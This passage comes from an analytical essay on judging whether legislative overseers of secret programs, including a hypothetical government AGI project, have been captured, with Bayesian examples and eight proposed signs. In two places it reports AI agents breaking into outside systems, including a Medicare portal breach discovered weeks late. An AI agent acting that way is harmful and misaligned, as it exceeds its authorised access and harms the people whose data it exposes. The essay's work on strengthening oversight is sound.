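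| Independence | Members of both parties press the agencies about specific failures | They continue |

In 2027 and 2028, hard questions from Democrats could reflect either party loyalty or independence. Questions from Republicans will be more informative, because an independent Republican would have to challenge agencies run by a president of the same party. Before the new Congress starts, researchers should record how members of both parties behaved in 2025 and 2026 as a fair baseline.

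Voters' interest in AI makes Hassan's hearings harder to interpret. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Even members who neglect oversight would therefore have good reason to hold hearings on AI. Hassan's announced hearings also concern commercial systems, so they will be better evidence about the influence of party and voters than about whether a secret government program has captured its overseers.

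In September 2026, while in the minority, Hassan wrote to the Department of Homeland Security to ask how it vetted and trained new immigration officers. She says it ignored her. She wrote again after the election and set a deadline of December 15, according to NHPR's *Homeland Security faces increased scrutiny from incoming U.S. Senate* (2026). If the department answers the second letter, the most likely reason will be her new power. A study that counted answered letters would then record an improvement in oversight, even though her independence had not changed.

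### Plans an agency never tries

In anticipatory compliance, an agency drops a plan because it expects its overseers to object. Intelligence officials told Zegart about "the threat of the green felt table", meaning having to explain themselves at a congressional hearing. She notes that such oversight can be powerful, but from outside it looks like no oversight.

The committees can also influence a plan once an agency tells them about it. Ott writes that the CIA almost always drops or greatly changes a covert action if the intelligence committees express strong reservations. He gives no count, and outsiders could not easily make one, because the plans and the objections are both secret and may leave no evidence for a researcher to find. Such changes are easier to see when the plans are public. In January 2026, for example, the immigration agency ICE abandoned plans for a detention center in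 Merrimack, New Hampshire, after local residents and the state's members of Congress objected, NHPR reports.

An example shows why a strict committee can look like a captured one. Suppose an agency has 20 doubtful plans a year. Each is worth 10 points to the agency if it goes ahead, but if the committee objects, the agency loses 40 points in money and embarrassment. The agency will try a plan only if the expected loss is below 10 points, so the chance of an objection must be below 25 percent.

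| Committee | Chance of an objection to each plan | Plans the agency tries | Expected objections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 20 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 20% | 20 | 4 |
| Captured | 2% | 20 | 0.4 |

The moderate committee has the most conflict with the agency and would probably look the most independent. The strict committee never has to object, while the captured one objects about once every two and a half years. But the public is much safer under the strict committee, because none of the doubtful plans goes ahead.

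Agencies sometimes misjudge their overseers, so even a strict committee should occasionally fight with its agency. These fights are most likely soon after a new chair takes over, before officials have learned what the committee will accept. If objections rise sharply in a strict chair's first year and then fall, the agency may have adapted. The fall would be more worrying if the agency's doubtful plans continued at the same rate.

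Congress can also restrain an agency in advance by writing rules into law, such as a duty to consult or report. Parker and Dull describe an argument that these rules spare legislators from monitoring every decision, so legislators who rely on them only appear to neglect oversight.

An idle committee could always claim anticipatory compliance, saying that the agency held back out of fear of it, so outsiders should want evidence before accepting the claim. An auditor with a clearance could look for draft plans that officials dropped, legal memos that predicted the committee's reaction, and proposals that returned after a strict chair left. Records declassified later provide another check, because they should contain few unlawful programs if fear of the committee deterred the agency.

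### What secrecy leaves visible

Outsiders see only part of a committee's record, and the overseers they want to judge help choose which part. In September 2023 the Senate Intelligence Committee held what Axios' *Senate Intel gets in on the AI conversation* (2023) called a "rare open hearing" on AI. The witnesses Axios named were two academics and Meta's chief AI scientist. Outsiders could learn what senators thought about AI companies, but they had little chance to see how the senators questioned an intelligence official.

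Zegart reports that intelligence officials get frustrated when Congress backs them in private and criticizes them in public. Jay Rockefeller did the opposite on wiretapping, objecting in a secret letter and staying silent in public. Researchers therefore can't correct the public record by assuming that every committee is tougher in private by the same amount.

The agencies also choose what the committees see. In 2020 John Ratcliffe, the director of national intelligence, announced that he would cut back briefings to Congress on election security. Zegart objected that written reports were no substitute, because members need to ask questions and hear the answers. Even an independent committee may produce few critical findings if it has little information. Before treating a lack of findings as evidence of capture, a researcher should find out what the committee asked for and what it received.

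Committees can choose secrecy even when the subject isn't classified. In 2023 the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, organized nine closed forums at which senators discussed AI with technology executives and others. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had asked him to open the meetings, complain that the Senate never released a comprehensive record of them. Without one, the public can't tell whether senators tested the executives' claims or simply accepted them.

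### Measures that become goals

People who know how they will be judged can formally meet a standard without doing what it was meant to encourage. In 2010 Representative Darrell Issa, who was about to lead the House Oversight Committee, said he wanted each of his seven subcommittees to hold "one or two hearings each week." Over 30 working weeks, that would be 210 to 420 hearings. A goal like this guarantees some activity, but it gives staff a reason to prefer easy hearings to long investigations.

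Agencies can respond in the same way. Zegart warned against treating oversight as a "check-the-box, submit-the-document" exercise, like filing a tax return. An agency that faces penalties for late reports could submit every report on time but include very little information.

| Measure | A cheap way to improve the score | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of hearings | Divide one hearing into three | What the committee did with what it learned |
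| Share of hard questions | Show officials the questions beforehand | Whether the answers revealed anything new |
| Reports delivered on time | Send thin reports | A cleared expert's grade for a random sample |
| Recommendations carried out | Recommend what the agency already plans | Only the recommendations the agency opposed |
| Secret dissents filed | Object routinely to everything | Whether each dissent identifies a specific problem |

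The better checks need more judgment than a count does, so reviewers will disagree about them more often. Committees could also learn to game them. An auditor can make this harder by choosing at random, after the year has ended, which programs to examine. Members would then have to do reasonable work on all of them.

### Combining the signs

Since every indicator has several explanations, an outsider has to combine them and decide how much each one matters. Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, gives a way to do this:

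odds of capture after seeing a sign = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the sign is if the committee is captured than if it is not. The odds of capture are the chance that the committee is captured divided by the chance that it is not, so a 30 percent chance gives odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43.

Suppose an outsider starts with that 30 percent chance, which is odds of about 0.43, and then learns that the committee holds few hearings. If a captured committee is 1.2 times as likely as an independent one to hold few hearings, the odds become 0.43 × 1.2, or about 0.51. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives a probability of 0.51/1.51, or about 34 percent, so learning this hardly changes the outsider's view.

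Suppose the outsider learns instead that the overseers knew about unlawful conduct and defended it. If this is six times as likely from a captured committee as from an independent one, the odds of capture become about 2.57, and the probability rises to 72 percent. The ratio of six is higher than the 2.7 used for publicly defending a doubtful program after its exposure, because these overseers already knew about the conduct and it was clearly unlawful.

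The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary committees. The table groups them by how they really behave, which an outsider can't see, and lists how many in each group would show each sign.

| What explains the committee's behavior | All committees | Hold few hearings | Knew of unlawful conduct and defended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| Neglect | 300 | 210 | 15 |
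| Deference or party loyalty | 200 | 100 | 50 |
| Independence | 200 | 40 | 5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 530 | 250 |

Of the 530 committees that hold few hearings, 180 are captured, again 34 percent. Knowing that a committee holds few hearings lowers the chance that it is independent from 20 percent to about 8 percent, and raises the chance that it is neglectful from 30 to 40 percent. Few hearings are therefore fairly good evidence that a committee is not doing its job, but poor evidence that an agency has captured it. Among the 250 committees that knew of unlawful conduct and defended it, neglect explains almost none, but deference or party loyalty still explains one in five.

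All these numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the outsider had begun with a 10 percent chance of capture, the strong sign would have raised it to only 40 percent. People who disagree about the starting figure can still discuss the likelihood ratio, so a study should publish both numbers.

Multiplying the ratios of many weak signs can be misleading. Suppose a committee holds few hearings, considers few bills, writes few reports, asks few written questions and makes few visits, and each sign has a ratio of 1.2. Multiplying the five ratios gives about 2.5, which would raise the chance of capture from 30 to 52 percent.

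This is a mistake if the signs share a cause. A committee with too few staff might show all five signs, whether or not it is captured. Once the outsider knows that the committee holds few hearings, the other four signs may be almost certain either way, so they add almost no evidence. The chance of capture should then stay near 34 percent. The correct ratio for each additional sign compares how likely it is in captured and uncaptured committees that have shown the earlier signs.

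Signs of independence can also share a cause. Suppose that after January 2027 a committee holds more hearings, asks harder questions and publishes more critical reports. Suppose also that each change is 1.5 times as likely if the committee is independent as if it is captured. Treating the changes as three separate signs would cut the chance of capture from 30 to 11 percent. But if all three result from the new majority's hostility to the president, the outsider should count them as one sign at most, which would lower the chance only to about 22 percent.

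## Signs that overseers of an AGI project had become its partners

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. If a government ran or directed a secret project to build it, a small group of legislators would probably oversee the project for the public, as the intelligence committees oversee spy agencies. Outsiders would again struggle to tell whether those legislators were testing the project's claims or helping it advance.

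### Federal AI bodies in late 2026

By early December 2026 the United States government had not announced an AGI project. The bodies it had announced coordinate policy, test companies' models or enforce the law. The lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that no project existed, because officials would have good reasons to hide one.

The most prominent is the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. The task force coordinates federal policy, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026), and does not build AI. Its leader, national intelligence director Jay Clayton, reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff.

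The Force has 120 days to report, so its findings are due around the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation among the Force's subjects. At its first meeting in October, the Force adopted a charter and commissioned the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study AI risks, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026).

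Clayton also said the Force had planned how to hold AI companies to the promises they made in an accord at the White House on September 29. The companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, company teams that verify them, outside auditors, and an independent committee of each company's board. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

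Some officials must now both promote and police AI. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is investigating several leading AI companies and is also a vice chair of the Force, whose mission is to keep America ahead in AI. The Justice Department announced its own task force in November to coordinate AI cases. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), that group will also advise on proposals to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar double role until Congress abolished it.

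Names are a poor guide to what these bodies do. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office in November, but that the office's existing programs continued as before.

### Evaluators and the White House

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, is the closest thing the federal government has to an independent inspector of AI. It tests companies' models for safety and capabilities. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that the White House was drawing the center closer and that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

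The AP relied on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. But the request followed several other changes that year.

- In April the White House asked the center's new director to resign days after he started. His successor left after a few months, and the center has had no permanent director since.
- In June officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. One of them was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.
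- In August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.
- In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the president's science office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributed this to a report by The Information, a news website.

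The change has reasonable arguments in its favor. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, which carries the AP story in full, adds that the move could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

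Critics worry that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the tech industry. The reports are good evidence that the White House has more control over the center than before, but they don't show that anyone has changed a finding. Outsiders can't easily check because the center has stopped publishing. If it resumes publishing, they could compare its results with other tests of the same models.

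The arrangement would be much more worrying if the government were building AGI, because the White House would then direct both the people building the system and the people inspecting it. A committee that relied on the center's results would in effect be relying on the project's own account.

### Requests for a secret framework

The executive order that Trump signed in June also called for a framework for regulating AI, which the administration still had not published by mid-October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators had asked administration officials about the industry's influence on the framework.

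If officials refuse to answer, that will show little about whether Congress's committees are independent, because the two senators belonged to the minority party and could not issue subpoenas. Democrats gain that power when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. It would be more suspicious if the same senators lost interest in the framework once they could demand it.

Requests with deadlines are easier to follow. FedScoop's *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia asked for a closed briefing by November 11 on Trump's use of AI chatbots. For each request like this, an outsider could record the dates of the letter, the deadline, any answer and any penalty, but would still find it hard to judge the quality of an answer given behind closed doors.

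A chair can also stop a committee from asking questions. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, complained in November that its chairman, Rick Crawford, had kept the committee out of interviews with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the company's top lawyer. Nvidia makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, and Himes wanted to know how some had reached China. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) records his complaint, but also lists Crawford among Republicans who broke with Trump over Huang's return to the company after a brief resignation, so calling him Nvidia's defender would be too simple.

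### How an AGI project would differ from a spy agency

An AGI project would probably change faster than most intelligence programs. Congress normally authorizes intelligence spending once a year. If a project trained a new model every four months, one annual act would have to cover three models, and members might be discussing a system the project had already replaced.

Testing methods are also less settled. Sayash Kapoor, an AI evaluation researcher, told the AP that there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps with little human help. Testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, so they could miss a serious mistake along the way, such as sharing the traveler's passport number with a stranger.

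Few people outside the industry have the skills to challenge an AGI project's engineers. The director whom the White House removed in April had worked for the AI company Anthropic, and some officials thought he was removed because of the administration's feud with the company. Experience at an AI company can therefore make someone a better inspector but also raise doubts about their loyalty. The same is true of CIA experience for intelligence committee staff.

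A state AGI project would probably depend on private companies for chips, data centers and engineers. Unlike a spy agency, these companies can lobby Congress openly, and their leaders also meet overseers in private. In July Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was due to host Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI after an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's servers. Warner's spokesperson would not describe the agenda (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat*). Warner may have planned to question them closely, but an outsider could not tell that meeting from a friendly one.

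Overseers might also use the project's own AI to read its reports. Suppose the project produces 2,000 test logs a month, 20 of which show serious failures, and the AI tool flags only ten of those for the committee. If staff read 100 of the other 1,990 logs at random, they would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one failure the tool had missed, and if they read 500, about a 95 percent chance. Staff could also use a competitor's tool, but it might have similar faults, so they should still read some logs themselves.

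Voters care more about AI than they usually do about intelligence work, so neglect is a less likely explanation for weak oversight, and deference may be a more likely one. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the AP that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* cites a report that intelligence agencies have sought a larger role in evaluating advanced models.

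### Eight signs

The table lists eight signs that the overseers of an AGI project may have become its partners. The last column shows where each sign comes from. "AI" means that events or proposals in 2026 raised the issue, while "intelligence" and "atomic energy" mean that the sign comes from the record of earlier committees. Nobody has tested these signs on an AGI project.

| Sign and measure | Data source | Who could see it | Evidence against capture | Likeliest false alarm | Origin |
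|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of pressure: demands to expand the project compared with demands to check it | Letters, reports, budget changes | Public in part; a cleared auditor in full | Members insist on a test or delay that the project opposes | Members believed in the project before they joined | Atomic energy |
| Outside testing: share of test results from evaluators the project did not choose | Test reports sent to the committee | Committee and its auditors | The committee sends its own evaluators and acts on their findings | Few outsiders have the skills and clearances | AI |
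| Notice delay: days until the committee hears of an incident | Incident logs and dated notices | Committee; the public later | The committee penalizes late notice | The project did not know about the incident | AI and intelligence |
| Spending conditions: share that the committee waives | Funding laws, secret annexes, waiver letters | Committee; the public if unclassified | Money stays frozen until the project complies | A new model made the condition pointless | Intelligence |
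| Refused requests: share that lead to no penalty | Letters, replies, subpoenas | Committee; the public for open letters | A subpoena or budget cut follows a refusal | The members asking lack the power to compel an answer | AI and intelligence |
| Recorded dissent: number and content of members' objections | Votes and a clerk's register | Members; the public if the clerk publishes totals | Members object to specific decisions | Members agree because the evidence is good | Intelligence |
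| Job and financial ties: share of members and staff with links to the project or its contractors | Financial disclosures, employment records | Public in part | People with ties recommend cuts as often as their colleagues | Most experts have worked in the industry | AI and intelligence |
| Public defense: share of incidents after which leaders defend the project before independent findings arrive | Speeches, interviews, votes | Everyone | Leaders wait for the findings | The project was not at fault | Intelligence |

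Outside testing is the most important addition to the intelligence record, because members can't judge a model by reading a description of it. Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have promoted independent evaluators, but the AP points out that companies can limit the evaluators' access and drop their evaluations. A tester whom the project can dismiss should count as one the project chose, even if someone else appointed them.

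Researchers should calculate the share of test results that come from independent evaluators separately for each kind of danger. Suppose a committee receives 100 test results, and 40 of them, or 40 percent, come from independent evaluators. If those 40 all concern factual errors, and the project ran every test of whether the model could escape its controls, the independent share is zero for the more serious danger.

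A waived spending condition is harder to interpret when technology changes quickly. If Congress froze $50 million until the project tested a particular model, and the project replaced that model two months later, a waiver would be sensible. The committee could avoid this problem by requiring a test of the most capable model in use, whatever the project calls it.

Overseers can have financial ties through their advisers as well as through their own investments. Four House Democrats noted in a November letter to Trump that Huang sits on the presidential council that the Force asked to study AI risks. The Force's charter also reportedly lists David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to lead the administration's AI policy, as an outside participant. Both men know the industry well, but a committee that relied on the council's study should also ask for one by people with no money at stake.

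Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. An investigation doesn't establish that they did, and this one concerns an official rather than a legislator, but it shows why records of overseers' ties should cover relatives.

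### Counting the days until notice

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans. OpenAI became aware of the breach in August, and the government learned of it on September 10, 84 days after it happened.

That total is the time OpenAI took to discover the breach plus the time from discovery to government notice. The exact date in August makes a large difference.

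| If OpenAI became aware on | Days to discover | Days from discovery to notice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1 | 44 | 40 | 84 |
| August 31 | 74 | 10 | 84 |

A long delay in discovering a breach suggests poor monitoring, while a long delay between discovery and notice suggests slow investigation or reluctance to tell. If a law had required notice within 15 days of discovery, OpenAI would have met the deadline only if it had learned of the breach on or after August 26.

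This example concerns a company and a government, not a legislature, so it is not evidence that any congressional committee was captured. For a state AGI project, a researcher would also need to measure the time between when the project told its superiors about the incident and when the committee heard about it. If the project told the White House within five days but the committee heard 60 days later, most of the delay would be the White House's fault.

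As with the intelligence agencies' late reports, the committee's response to a late notice would be better evidence of whether it is independent than the delay.

A project can have a short average reporting delay and still monitor itself poorly. Suppose one project discovers four of its ten incidents and reports each within two days, while another discovers all ten and reports each within five. The first has the shorter delay but never tells its overseers about the other six incidents. The committee should therefore also record how many incidents outsiders find first.

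The committee also has to decide which incidents the project must report. Anthropic and OpenAI alone are investigating tens of thousands, according to an Axios report cited in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). A project with 20,000 incidents a year would send the committee about 55 notices a day, and staff could easily miss a serious one. The committee needs a threshold, such as any unauthorized entry into an outside computer system. If the project sets the threshold, it can make its record look better by leaving out the incidents that take longest to explain.

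AI companies may eventually have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass safeguards. The Super Intelligence Force's charter reportedly proposes examining whether to require this. The Force is also expected to review how companies and agencies report incidents now, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). A duty to notify the executive branch would not by itself help Congress, because officials could withhold the notices from it.

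### Who should watch a nationalized project

Some people want the government to take over AI development. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that the country can't leave it to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes the opposite view, observing that major technological revolutions usually bring calls for central management or even government ownership in the name of goals such as safety, security and protecting jobs.

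Government ownership would remove private owners' profit motive, but it would also weaken an existing check. Today federal officials can investigate a company that hides a dangerous failure. If the government owned the project, those investigators would work for the same president as the engineers, so Congress's own overseers would matter more.

The main oversight proposals before Congress in late 2026 concern private companies. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to oversee the industry. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that his bill would suspend work on advanced AI until regulators set safety requirements, and permanently ban AI that exceeds the human brain in most functions. Companies that violated the law could be broken up, and their executives could go to prison. These penalties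 would do little to deter a government-run project.

Other proposals would be easier to adapt. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to stop companies from deploying catastrophically risky models. If Congress applied such rules to a state project, its overseers would get dated notices and independent test results. But someone outside the project's chain of command would need to hold the power to stop deployment.

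Congress has also considered which members should oversee AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee on AI, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House in January, has not ruled out a select panel. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the panel to protect their own committees' authority over AI, but they also have a reasonable argument. When the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy overlooked something, few other legislators knew enough to notice.

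Suppose an AGI project has a 20 percent chance of winning over any one committee. If three committees oversee it and none influences another, the chance that it wins over all three is 0.8 percent (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The real chance would be higher, because the committees would hear the same briefings and might worry about the same foreign rival. Having three committees would also give the project more chances to find an ally, as agencies did when they bypassed Lee Hamilton's committee and appealed to the appropriators.

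In November, House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. The caucus plans to respond quickly to AI failures by asking members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence community what went wrong. That could give Congress answers within hours. But if those contacts work for the project, members will hear the project's explanation first, so the caucus should also have independent engineers it can call.

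### The case for partnership in a race

Supporters of close partnership argue that the United States must not lose a race for powerful AI. STL.News reports that Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* the country would run a serious risk if it came second. While working in the White House, Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models and hinder innovation. On this view, overseers of an AGI project should help it get money, electricity and staff, and keep their criticism private.

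Partnership between overseers and a project can have some benefits. If a hostile government were about to gain a dangerous advantage, a committee that insisted on months of hearings could make the public less safe. Engineers may also be franker with people they trust. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, at least, often heard about decisions in advance.

The argument for skipping a safety test to stay ahead depends on how close the race is. An independent test that takes three weeks would use about 12 percent of a six-month lead over the nearest rival, but 75 percent of a four-week lead. Overseers therefore need good evidence about the rival before they agree to skip the test.

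Under the current arrangements, some of that evidence would come from Clayton, who has a stake in the answer. He heads the agencies that assess foreign AI programs as director of national intelligence, but he also heads the Force and is responsible for keeping America ahead of those programs. A committee could ask analysts outside the Force to estimate the rival's progress, and compare those analysts' earlier estimates with what happened.

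Overseers can respond quickly to an AGI project without being compliant. They could promise to answer urgent requests within 48 hours and have engineers ready to examine them, while remaining free to refuse. If they approve 50 urgent requests in a row and later learn that the project's rival was never close, racing that rival is a poor excuse for approving another.

Trahan has also objected that the Force lacks a lasting strategy backed by congressional authorization. The same problem could weaken oversight of an AGI project. Without a law setting the project's goals and limits, a committee would have no agreed standard for deciding whether the project had gone too far.

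### A busy committee and a quiet one

Suppose two committees each oversee an AGI project for a year, and each project has four serious incidents. One committee holds 60 hearings and considers nine bills. The other holds 12 hearings and considers one bill. By the usual measures, the first committee looks much more vigilant.

A cleared auditor then scores both committees on the eight signs, using thresholds fixed before the year began. "Yes" means the sign points toward capture.

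| Sign | Points toward capture if | Busy committee | Quiet committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of pressure, from −1 (check) to +1 (expand) | Above +0.3 | Yes: +0.6 | No: −0.4 |
| Test results from evaluators the project did not choose | Below 30% | Yes: 20 of 200, or 10% | No: 30 of 50, or 60% |
| Median notice delay | Over 30 days | Yes: 75 days | No: 6 days |
| Spending conditions waived | Over half | Yes: 5 of 5 | No: 0 of 2 |
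| Refused requests with no penalty | Over half | Yes: 12 of 12 | No: 0 of 2 |
| Recorded dissents | None | No: 3 | Yes: 0 |
| Staff who left for the project or its contractors | Over 20% | Yes: 6 of 20, or 30% | No: 1 of 10, or 10% |
| Incidents after which the chair defended the project before independent findings arrived | Over half | Yes: 4 of 4 | No: 0 of 4 |

The busy committee shows seven of the eight signs, and the quiet committee shows only one. The busy committee used many of its hearings to argue for more computing power and faster deployment. It received four times as many test results as the quiet committee, but only 20 of them were independent, compared with 30 of the quiet committee's.

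The quiet committee held one hearing after the project missed its first notice deadline, then froze $50 million of the project's funding. Later notices arrived within a week. The committee needed few hearings after that because the project's managers had learned that delays would cost them money.

Recorded dissent is misleading in both cases. One stubborn member wrote all three of the busy committee's dissents, and the others ignored her. The quiet committee had no dissents because every member supported its strict conditions. Dissent would be a better sign if the auditor counted it only in decisions where the committee sided with the project.

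The score of seven shows that the busy committee behaves like the project's partner, but not whether the project won over the committee's members or they were enthusiasts from the start. The seven signs may also share a cause, so the auditor should not count them as seven separate pieces of evidence.

Outsiders would see much less than the auditor. If they could see only the dissents, the job moves and the chairs' public statements, they would count two signs of capture in the busy committee and one in the quiet committee, while the auditor would count seven and one. With the smaller gap, people might easily trust the wrong committee because it held 60 hearings. The auditor could correct this by publishing the other five results as simple totals, such as "two requests refused, two penalties imposed", without revealing how the AI works.
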